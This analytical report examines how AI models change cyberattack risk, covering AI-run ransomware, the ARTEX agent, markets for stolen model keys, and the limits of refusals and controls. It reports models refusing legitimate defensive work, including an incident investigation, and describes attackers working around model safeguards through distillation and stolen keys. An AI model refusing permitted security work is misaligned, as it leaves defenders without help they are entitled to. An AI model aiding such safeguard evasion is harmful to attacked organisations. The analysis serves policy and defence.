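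Training a model passes on broader knowledge, because the model learns from a huge number of published explanations and programs and can apply them to cases that none of them covers. The developer pays for the training once, and each user pays only for running the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90% on a test of attack knowledge from MITRE. The test was multiple choice, so it did not measure whether the model could break into a system.

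*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that one research agent's success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with models released from around November 2025. People who already had such a tool could get the improvement by switching to a newer model, without further work by the tool's author.

Models can also learn from each other through distillation. According to Anthropic, Z.ai prepared for the release of GLM-5.3 by turning public collections of software flaws into practice challenges and gathering a leading American model's solutions. Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can gain dangerous hacking skills even when the conversations it was trained on contain little about hacking, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and did not measure how much GLM-5.3 gained this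 way. If the account is right, though, a hacking skill can now pass from one model to another without a human expert having to explain it.

An AI agent can carry out an attack without its user learning the technique. Each attack uses computing power, which has cost from a few dollars to a few thousand in tests so far. The operator still has to choose a target and notice mistakes. In the JadePuffer case of July 2026, a single attacker used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation with the victim. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that the agent rewrote exploit code in 31 seconds. But the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attack apparently left the victim's data impossible to recover. A security specialist told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially run the same kind of operation.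 The case is better evidence that such a person could do damage than that they could collect a ransom, since an experienced criminal would have checked the bitcoin address.

Sellers, unlike the suppliers on the other routes, have a reason to prevent copying. For example, one seller of EDR killers accepted no more than seven clients. Buyers need hardly any technical knowledge, but they pay again for each new version and have to judge whether the seller is honest. A technique that is only for sale therefore spreads more slowly than one in a free tool, unless a copy leaks.

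### The three techniques side by side

The certificate column below covers logging in with a wrongly issued certificate, except where it mentions signed malware.

| | Shellcode | EDR bypass | Certificate abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the skill | Exploit developers who could write assembly | Malware writers and professional testers who knew the operating system in depth | A few specialists in company directories |
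| When it was published | Common kinds were free to download by the early 2000s | No single date, because new methods keep appearing | June 2021 |
| When a tool appeared | October 2003 (Metasploit) | On sale by May 2022, possibly earlier | August 2021 |
| When models could do it | 2022, for 16 of 30 complete programs | 2025, in about 8% of attempts against one product | Probably 2025, but no public test measured it directly |
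| What stays scarce | Exploits for new flaws in well-defended programs | Methods that vendors cannot yet detect | Access to a network with loose rules and, for signed malware, private keys |

In each case, the technique was available in a tool before there was public evidence that a model could perform it. Almost 19 years passed between Metasploit and models' first good results on complete shellcodes, compared with about four years for certificates. Capable language models only arrived in the early 2020s, so the gap is longer for older techniques, and the difference is not evidence that skills now spread faster. The same two researchers wrote the certificate paper and its attack tools and chose the seven-week delay between them, so that delay doesn't show how fast techniques normally spread either.

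The last row of the table is more useful for judging what AI will change. Better models are directly reducing the shortage of new exploits. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated set up agents to search continuously for flaws in network equipment, and the agents produced more than a dozen possible new ones in one month. The group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

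Evasion may be starting to change in the same way. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Evasion requires this constant renewal, but experienced spies designed the process and adjusted it when necessary, so the case does not show that a beginner could keep it going. Anthropic writes that attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory".

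Better models do less to relieve the shortage of network access and private keys, which are not knowledge that a model can learn.

### What criminals pay for models

Criminals trade access to the models as well as attack tools. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login software company Okta, found grey-market services offering 70–90% off the official subscription prices. One charged 5–15% of the official price per token. A mistake by its operators revealed that it had 881 users, but many of them may have had nothing to do with hacking. Some customers want cheaper help with programming, and others live in China, where they often can't get the leading American models directly.

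Some of the access on sale is stolen. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, analysed data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data included thousands of valid login sessions for technology and AI companies, and dozens of working keys. Such thefts left one software architect with an unexpected bill for $25,000 and an organisation with one for nearly $1 million. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key.

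Stolen keys can support a whole campaign. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist who targeted European politics ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Some AI companies now detect this abuse, log the affected customers out and remove their payment cards to limit the bill.

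Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) lists prices for altered models, which sellers advertise as "uncensored", from a few dozen dollars for entry-level access to thousands for professional systems. Rapid7 warns that prices are volatile and many services are deceptive. One assistant for fraudsters cost a few hundred dollars a month when it appeared in 2023. Most of these products are interfaces to commercial models or adapted versions of open-weight ones. The best-known brand, WormGPT, closed in August 2023, and the current products that use its name share none of its code.

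Outright fraud is common too. Okta contacted a seller who wanted $40 for an account with an AI video service, but the offer was a scam. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their login details. Beginners are the least able to recognise such tricks, which may be one reason so many newcomers on criminal forums were disappointed with AI.

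Open-weight models offer much of the same freedom without a criminal middleman. But Aaron Walton, a threat analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required considerable expertise and computing power. By the autumn, however, cheap Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX servers that investigators examined.

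### How well the limits work

The best evidence that refusals have an effect is Z.ai's abandoned attempt to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic reports that the safeguards degraded the results until Z.ai gave up. Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. Refusals by one model therefore protect the public only to the extent that the alternatives are less capable or just as strict.

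Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 show a similar pattern. All the hacking cases involved its weaker models, and it found no malicious hacking with Fable or the Mythos models. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can only count the cases it detects, and neither Fable nor the Mythos models were available for the whole period.

Refusals are also inconsistent. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for exactly the same actions. They propose judging the technical content of a request rather than its stated purpose. A company would consider how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise it would otherwise take. It would weigh these against the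 benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. This approach would make refusals more consistent, but each company would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Strict refusals hinder defenders. Fable passes security questions to a less capable model, and when Mishcon de Reya tested it, routine professional work that would not help an attacker also triggered the safeguards. According to Happe and colleagues, Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model after the July attack because Claude Opus had refused to help investigate. A refusal during an emergency can do real damage, especially to a small organisation with no specialist to take over.

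Identity checks screen a model's users rather than their individual requests. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would ask some new users for a government-issued identity document and a live selfie. It can also demand verification when an account shows signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail. Anthropic has not published figures on how many attackers this deters. Illicit access was still selling at deep discounts that summer, which suggests that the checks had not made it scarce. The checks also cannot stop attackers from using stolen keys. Kirk recommends that key owners set spending caps and limit where a key works.

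Restricting a model to selected customers seems to work better, but only until open-weight models catch up, which typically takes about half a year. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that every attempt to reach it failed. The company has also seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although Chinese laboratories copied its public models on a huge scale.

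Governments can impose much broader limits at short notice. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models worldwide. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Lawfare reports that the models returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order.

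No public evidence shows that the withdrawal hindered attackers. There is little reason to expect that it did, because the attackers in Anthropic's cases used weaker models that the order did not cover. The harm to legitimate users is much better documented. The order might have been more useful if attackers had been about to gain access to the two models, but nothing published so far shows that they were.

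Countries had tried earlier to control attack software through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates its members' export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. They added intrusion software to its list in 2013. Researchers and software companies objected that the rules would obstruct ordinary security work, such as reporting a flaw to someone in another country. Happe and colleagues write that the United States declined to apply the original wording, and that the backlash led to narrower rules that allowed legitimate research.

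None of these limits works once a developer has published a model's weights, and users can then also remove its built-in safeguards. De Gregorio therefore suggests testing models for specific dangerous abilities before release and restricting only those abilities, not the whole model. This would preserve most of the benefits of open models, but De Gregorio concedes that separating one ability from the rest is technically difficult.

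### Whether to publish attack research

Security researchers have disagreed for decades about how much to publish. Supporters of full disclosure want flaws and tools published immediately, so that vendors have to act and defenders know what they face. Vendors generally prefer responsible disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes the details later, usually after a patch is available.

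The certificate research illustrates the defenders' case for publishing. The configuration mistakes were already widespread, and keeping quiet would not have corrected them. A criminal could have discovered them and used them for years while no one knew how to respond. But publication does not guarantee a repair, and many networks still contain the same mistakes.

Private reporting has recently produced more impressive results. Firefox received 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the fixes in a single release. This is strong evidence that vendors fix flaws they learn about. It does not support publishing attack tools, because Mozilla could fix the flaws without criminals having the same information.

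Disclosure of any kind also needs someone with the time to act on it, and a small volunteer project can fall behind even when everyone who contacts it is trying to help. Normally, about 15% of the flaws reported to the curl project were real. In 2025 this fell to 5%, as people sent in convincing AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards. The reports have since improved so much that curl's maintainers spend hours a day on good ones.

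Attackers now work faster, which strengthens the case against publication. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit within an hour, even the most careful disclosure puts users at risk as soon as the patch comes out. However, this had not caused an obvious wave of attacks by September 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that vendors had issued patches at record rates over the preceding months without a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC has since described an increase in attacks, but it involved familiar weaknesses, so it is not good evidence that disclosing new flaws was the cause.

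Responsible disclosure is harder to apply to AI agents. Happe and colleagues argue that it is practically impossible for a general attack agent, because the agent does not target one flaw that a vendor could patch before publication. The agent's developer also cannot know what it will be able to do once users connect it to a stronger model. A developer who later regrets the release can do little once others have copied the agent, as with ARTEX, which was copied thousands of times.

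Making such agents available could still help the many organisations that cannot afford professional testers, because an agent could find their mistakes before a criminal does. Happe and colleagues think AI could improve access to security testing in the long run, but they expect attackers to benefit more at first. They therefore consider it reasonable to discuss restricting the most dangerous tools and models until defenders are better prepared.

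The argument for openness is much stronger for research that identifies a particular mistake than for a framework that attacks whatever it finds. Administrators can act on the research immediately, whereas the framework mainly makes testing cheaper. A company could also provide that testing to verified customers, but small organisations would then depend on whoever decides which customers qualify. Developers could instead give defenders a head start by holding back attack tools, as Schroeder and Christensen did. But a head start only protects organisations that use it to test and repair their systems, and the ones that most need free tools often have the fewest people to do that work.

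## How many capable attackers there are

Nobody knows how many people can carry out an expert intrusion, because attackers hide, spies more successfully than criminals, and one person may work under several names. A simple model still helps work out how AI could change the number, and counts of attacks provide a partial check.

### What attacker scarcity protects

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most organisations have relied on attacker scarcity for their security. In its example, a software company with 50 employees and mediocre defences faces little risk of a targeted, expert intrusion, because the few attackers with that ability have more valuable targets. Large companies benefit too, since they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts. If AI makes the expert parts of an attack easy, attackers can go after the small company as well, and the large one faces more attempts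 than it planned for. Irregular expects the first problem to be more security alerts than analysts can review.

AI can increase the number of capable attackers just by speeding up the steps where attackers used to get stuck, while a person directs the rest. Tests that count only attacks an AI completes without human help can therefore miss real progress.

The 50-person company is not quite as safe as the example suggests. The scarcity of the best attackers has protected small companies from them, but average ransomware gangs already attack companies of that size. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims, in which 30.6% of attacks hit organisations with 11 to 100 employees.

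Few people may have the necessary skill, or those who have it may lack the time to attack everyone. AI could ease both shortages, but only the shortage of skill keeps newcomers out.

### A threshold model

Suppose that N people are willing to break into computers, and that a given target demands a minimum level of skill, called the threshold. The capable attackers are the willing people whose skill exceeds it. If skill follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits human height fairly well, their number is:

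N × (1 − Φ(T))

Here T is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average, and Φ(T) is the share of people below it.

As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose that 100,000 people are willing to attack a target, and that a successful attack takes skill at least 2.5 standard deviations above their mean. AI lowers that threshold to 1.5, and better defence then raises it to 2.

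| Situation | Threshold | Share of willing people who are capable | Capable attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.5 | 0.62% | About 620 |
| With AI | 1.5 | 6.68% | About 6,680 |
| With AI and better defence | 2.0 | 2.28% | About 2,280 |

The drop multiplies the number of capable attackers by almost 11, because very few people are at the edge of a bell curve and the number rises quickly towards the middle. For the same reason, better defence that undoes half of the drop excludes almost three-quarters of the newly capable attackers, although it still leaves 3.7 times as many capable attackers as before AI.

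The same fall in threshold would also increase the number of capable attackers by a larger proportion for better-defended organisations. If the threshold of a very well-defended organisation fell from 3.5 to 2.5, the number would rise 27-fold, from about 23 to 620. For a poorly defended organisation, a fall from 0.5 to −0.5 would raise it only about 2.2-fold, from about 30,850 to 69,150. However, AI has probably lowered the thresholds of the best-defended organisations by less, since the low-skilled attacker that Amazon found gave up on well-defended networks. If the threshold fell by only a quarter of a standard deviation, from 3.5 to 3.25, the number of capable attackers would rise from 23 to about 58.

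Nobody has measured whether hacking skill follows a bell curve. If very skilled people are more common than the curve implies, a larger number of attackers were already capable without AI, and the same help from AI multiplies that number by a smaller factor.

A more serious problem is that the model treats AI as adding the same amount to everyone's skill. That may be a fair approximation for a chatbot that gives advice. An agent that does the work itself sets a minimum, because anyone who can run it is at least as capable as the agent. It makes nobody newly capable until it reaches the target's threshold, at which point everyone who has it becomes capable at the same time. If one in ten of the 100,000 people had an agent that had reached the threshold, the number of capable attackers would jump from about 620 to about 10,560. RAND's results fit a minimum better than an equal addition to everyone's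 skill, since chatbots gave novices little clear benefit and an agent later solved every challenge.

The number of willing people could also grow. If years of training deter people with only a casual interest, some of them may try once they can skip the training. Doubling N would double every count in the table.

### When money or fear of arrest is the limit

Criminals also have to turn their access into money. If one capable attacker in ten manages this, the number of paid attackers is a tenth of the number in the table, but AI still multiplies it by almost 11. If the criminal economy instead has room for a fixed number of people, say 500, the number of paid attackers stays at 500 after AI, and the roughly 6,000 newly capable people have no way to earn anything.

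Some of the security experts Murray and colleagues consulted thought the real limit was of this second kind. They thought the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate was being accepted by a gang, and noted that LockBit asked applicants for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement, to work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can get. Other experts objected that extortion depends on reputation, because victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a gang they have heard of.

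Newcomers would also have to share the proceeds. Victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024, and Murray and colleagues roughly estimate that 3,000 people worked as affiliates, which comes to about $270,000 each before costs. If ten times as many people shared the same sum, each would get about $27,000, less than the $30,000 a year that the researchers assume a Russian security professional earns. This is an extreme case, because more attacks would probably bring in more money, but many newcomers could still make extortion a much less attractive job.

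These limits do not apply to activists who want to cause disruption or to spies on a government salary. Hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure in the year to mid-2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The economics of ransomware is therefore a poor guide to how many people might attack a hospital or a power grid.

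Fear of arrest has a different effect because avoiding arrest takes a separate skill. Mafiaboy could take down Yahoo but not stay hidden, and Amazon's attacker left victims' data on a public server. Suppose that staying out of prison requires a skill of 2.2 in the illustration, and that AI does not change this. People who attack only if they can get away with it must then pass the higher of the two thresholds, so AI raises the number who do from about 620 to 1,390 instead of to 6,680. The arrest threshold matters much less to attackers in countries that do not prosecute attacks on foreigners, or to teenagers who never think about prison.

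### More attackers or more attacks from each

The number of successful attacks is the product of three quantities:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success

A tenfold rise in successful attacks could mean ten times as many attackers, or the same attackers making ten times as many attempts. Police can do a lot to reduce attacks by arresting a few very active criminals, but they cannot arrest thousands of beginners, many of them abroad.

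The number of victims per attacker would best distinguish the two. Murray and colleagues collected several estimates for ransomware from before agents were widely used. LockBit had about 190 affiliates and attacked more than 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three a year per affiliate. Two affiliates who pleaded guilty in the United States had each carried out at least 12 attacks, one over three years and the other over two. Leaked LockBit data from early 2025 imply four or five a year.

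If AI mainly makes existing criminals faster, the average number of victims per affiliate should rise well above three to six. If it mainly brings in newcomers, the number of affiliates should grow while the average stays level or falls. The average can be misleading, because a few people may be responsible for most of the activity. One of the experts pointed out that the top eight sellers of access to hacked networks account for 80% of the offers.

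Seized or leaked gang databases are the best source for counting attackers, since they often list each affiliate separately. Cryptocurrency payments can show how many people share the ransoms, and arrest records can show whether more suspects have no history of computer crime. Investigators can also link attacks to one operator through technical traces, as Wiz did with the task counter in an ARTEX campaign. Counting gang names is much less reliable, because gangs rename themselves and affiliates move between them. Recognising attackers by their habits may get harder as more of them run the same agents.

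The best-documented cases from autumn 2026 involve more attempts per attacker. VAPOR PANDA, for example, was an established group that used ARTEX to reach more targets. Newcomers are harder to identify because investigators have no earlier attacks to compare theirs with. The lack of clear cases is therefore only weak evidence that there are few newcomers.

### How a risk study estimated uplift

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published one of the first systematic attempts to estimate how AI changes the risk from cyberattacks. They modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each type, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with AI that could solve increasingly difficult tasks from two sets of security exercises.

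Nine human experts made the second set of estimates for only one type of attack, because the work took so long. For all nine types, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different security specialists.

The human and simulated assessments both covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. The starting figure shows how rough such counts are. The researchers assumed a total of about 700 ransomware affiliates, of which 200 were groups of this kind. They estimated that 80 of these groups targeted companies of the right size, that 32 of those both encrypted and stole data, and that about ten of those 32 got in through flaws in internet-facing software.

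| Most likely value | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves all the exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Groups multiplied by attempts | 2,000 | 2,580 | 4,500 |

The simulated experts estimated that the strongest AI would raise the number of groups by 80% but the attempts per group by only 25%, so most of the extra attacks would come from new attackers. They thought that attempting more attacks would increase the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. ARTEX has since made their estimate of attempts per group look too cautious, as its agents can attack dozens of targets overnight and many operators seem not to mind the risk of detection.

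An increase from 10 to 18 groups is far smaller than the elevenfold rise in the threshold illustration. It corresponds to lowering a threshold of 2.5 by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The simulated experts gave non-technical reasons for expecting so few newcomers, such as the need for money, criminal contacts and a team that can work together.

The uncertainty is much larger than the estimated change. The plausible range for the number of groups was 1 to 40 without AI and about 5 to 64 with AI that solves all the exercises. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

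The AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage from seven of the nine types of attack and reduced it from the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the decreases may be a product of the method, because the experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

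The number of ransomware attackers targeting small companies rose, while the number targeting large ones hardly changed. This agrees with Irregular's expectation that smaller organisations will lose some of their protection, but not with its expectation that large ones will face many more serious attempts.

The study left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers could use AI without safeguards, both of which tend to exaggerate the risk. But AI has advanced a great deal since then. Models that can cross AISI's hardened Zero Energy network without help are probably closer to the study's strongest AI than to the AI of late 2025.

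### What the counts show

The number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, and the FBI identified 67 new kinds of ransomware in 2024, according to figures that Murray and colleagues cite. The number of groups can rise without any new attackers, because existing gangs sometimes split up. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and after such operations more affiliates began working alone.

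Gangs claimed roughly 600 to 800 victims a month around the beginning of 2025. Attackers did not yet widely use capable AI agents, so these counts are more useful as a baseline than as evidence about AI. Gangs also choose which victims to name, and may invent some or leave out those that paid.

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose more than sevenfold, from fewer than seven reports to about 52. Many of the breaches may have involved AI.

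The number of separate attacks may have risen by much less. If an attacker breaks into one supplier, many of its customers may each have to file a report. The attacks on Japanese financial institutions had also caused a national scandal, which may have led other companies to look for intruders and find old break-ins. Sixteen days is also a short enough period that it may have been unusually bad. Even so, an increase this large makes it hard to argue that nothing changed in autumn 2026, though it does not show how many attackers were responsible.

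The UK's figures are even less informative about AI. Computer Weekly reports that Richard Horne of the NCSC linked 200 attacks on critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026 to hostile states. Without a comparable figure for earlier years, this does not establish a trend. Hostile states also had skilled staff long before AI.

### The UK's forecasts and what followed

Official forecasts are another check, because they record what well-informed people expected before they knew the outcome. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, but by different amounts for different attackers. The least skilled would get significant help with phishing and moderate help with malware and exploits, in both cases from a low base, but no help with moving through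 a victim's network.

RAND's chatbot trial and the research on criminal forums suggest that the NCSC's forecast was accurate for most of the two years it covered. But by January and February 2026, the low-skilled attacker that Amazon described was asking a model how to reach the remaining systems in a victim's network, which was the kind of help the NCSC had ruled out for beginners.

The NCSC also proposed that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. Volume alone is a poor indicator because it can rise for other reasons, such as a shortage of security staff or a change in the law on reporting breaches.

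The NCSC's next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. It considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely to be developed before 2027, which in British intelligence assessments means a probability of about 25–35%, and expected skilled people to remain involved. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could cross Zero Energy unaided, though nobody was defending it. In VAPOR PANDA's real attacks, the operator still intervened at important points. The forecast was therefore roughly right about real attacks but too cautious about AI's capabilities.

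The NCSC was more accurate about weak defences. It expected that some systems would keep pace with AI-assisted attacks but a large proportion would not, and that attacks on known flaws that owners had not fixed would increase. The autumn attacks mostly exploited weaknesses of this sort.

The NCSC was right that AI tools would become a commodity but less accurate about how. In 2024 it expected capable groups to sell such tools to anyone willing to pay, and in 2025 it expected skilled criminals to offer them as a service. Criminals do sell access to AI, but the tool that spread fastest, ARTEX, was free, so beginners did not need to find or pay a criminal supplier.

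Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States warned that advanced AI was likely to increase the risk to businesses and governments within months. ARTEX appeared five weeks later. The warning was much vaguer than the NCSC's assessments, but its timeline was more accurate.

In November 2026, Horne said that the UK would likely face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that these could include ransomware attacks using AI-powered malware. Horne blamed old, neglected systems for much of the danger, saying that "for decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (quoted in Constantin's *NCSC annual review*, 2026). The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says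 that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that earlier in 2026 the NCSC expected attackers to use AI against known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. It is too early to judge that forecast, but the date already looks late, because something close to this was happening within months. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks after Horne's warning, and VAPOR PANDA's instructions in October covered American organisations in fields that included nuclear energy.

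Such forecasts predict advances too late partly because AI progress sped up. A two-year forecast based on the rate AISI estimated in November 2025 would predict an eightfold increase in the length of hacking task that models can complete, but AISI's later estimate implies an increase of about 34-fold.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics mostly accept that models perform impressively in tests, but they object that a test cannot establish whether criminals will use an ability or how much harm they will do with it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that attackers adopt a technology only if it helps their operation as a whole, for example by cutting costs or reaching many more victims. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it lets more people take part.

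Their best example is phishing. Researchers had shown that language models could write convincing phishing emails, and criminals could use ChatGPT from November 2022. Yet the FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. An industry group's count rose until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free website addresses. If losing free addresses affected phishing more than gaining AI-written emails did, writing had probably never been the main limit.

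The tests may have measured the wrong thing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that some scammers deliberately make their emails obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. Those scammers would have little use for a model that writes flawless emails.

The sceptics also point to the history of research on fooling image-recognition systems with tiny, calculated changes to a picture. The best-known paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the technique to cause harm in a working system. Attackers found easier methods, such as wearing a mask.

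Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading chatbots with 100 realistic technical questions that an intruder might ask. The chatbots answered at least 90% of them, but their accuracy ranged from 33% to 55%. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because users still needed enough knowledge to ask the right questions and judge the answers. A capability test alone might have made the results look alarming.

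Hughes and colleagues' Cambridge research on criminal forums supports this view with evidence about what criminals did. It found little sign that AI made up for beginners' lack of skill. Sceptics also distrust the more alarming reports because many come from companies that sell security products or AI.

Sceptics can add that money and fear of arrest also limit attackers, and that defenders have AI too. If a company uses AI to find and fix its security flaws first, a more skilled attacker may find nothing to exploit.

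Lukošiūtė and Swanda did not claim that the risk would stay moderate. They accepted that adoption might simply be gradual, and that capability tests could serve as an early warning. They also named developments that would raise the risk, such as a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training, or a freely available tool that automated the stages of a ransomware attack after the break-in. Swanda later co-wrote the study by Murray and colleagues, an attempt to connect test results with real harm, as the 2025 paper had called for.

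### Which objections the autumn of 2026 answered

In autumn 2026, criminals and state-linked groups used ARTEX within weeks of its release, and thousands of installations followed. This disproved the claim that attackers would not adopt AI on a large scale. The forum research ended in July 2026, just before the tool appeared, so its findings may still be right about the earlier period.

In early 2025, the software that turns a model into an agent often had to be custom-built, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda said took "immense skill". ARTEX provided it for free, and cheap models with few effective safeguards were good enough to run it. These conditions are close to those the two researchers had said would considerably raise the risk. Their framework therefore gives more reason for worry now than it did in 2025.

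The autumn attacks also weakened the objection that success in tests does not lead to real harm. Attackers using ARTEX stole data from South Korean financial firms and broke into foreign ministries. The increase in Japan's breach reports suggests that the effect went beyond a few well-publicised cases. None of this evidence separates the harm AI added from the harm the same attackers would have done without it.

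The sceptics' point about novelty has held up better, since the new tools mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. But familiar attacks can still cause more harm if more people are able to carry them out. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recognised this when they listed a larger number of attackers as a separate danger.

It is still unclear whether many beginners have become capable attackers. The inexperienced hacker who breached 14 companies with vague prompts is a clear example, but one case does not show how many others there are.

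The objections about money and arrest are also unanswered. If attackers have used AI to overcome those obstacles too, the gang databases that police seize in 2027 should contain many more affiliates than LockBit's 190, including people who had never broken into a network before 2026.
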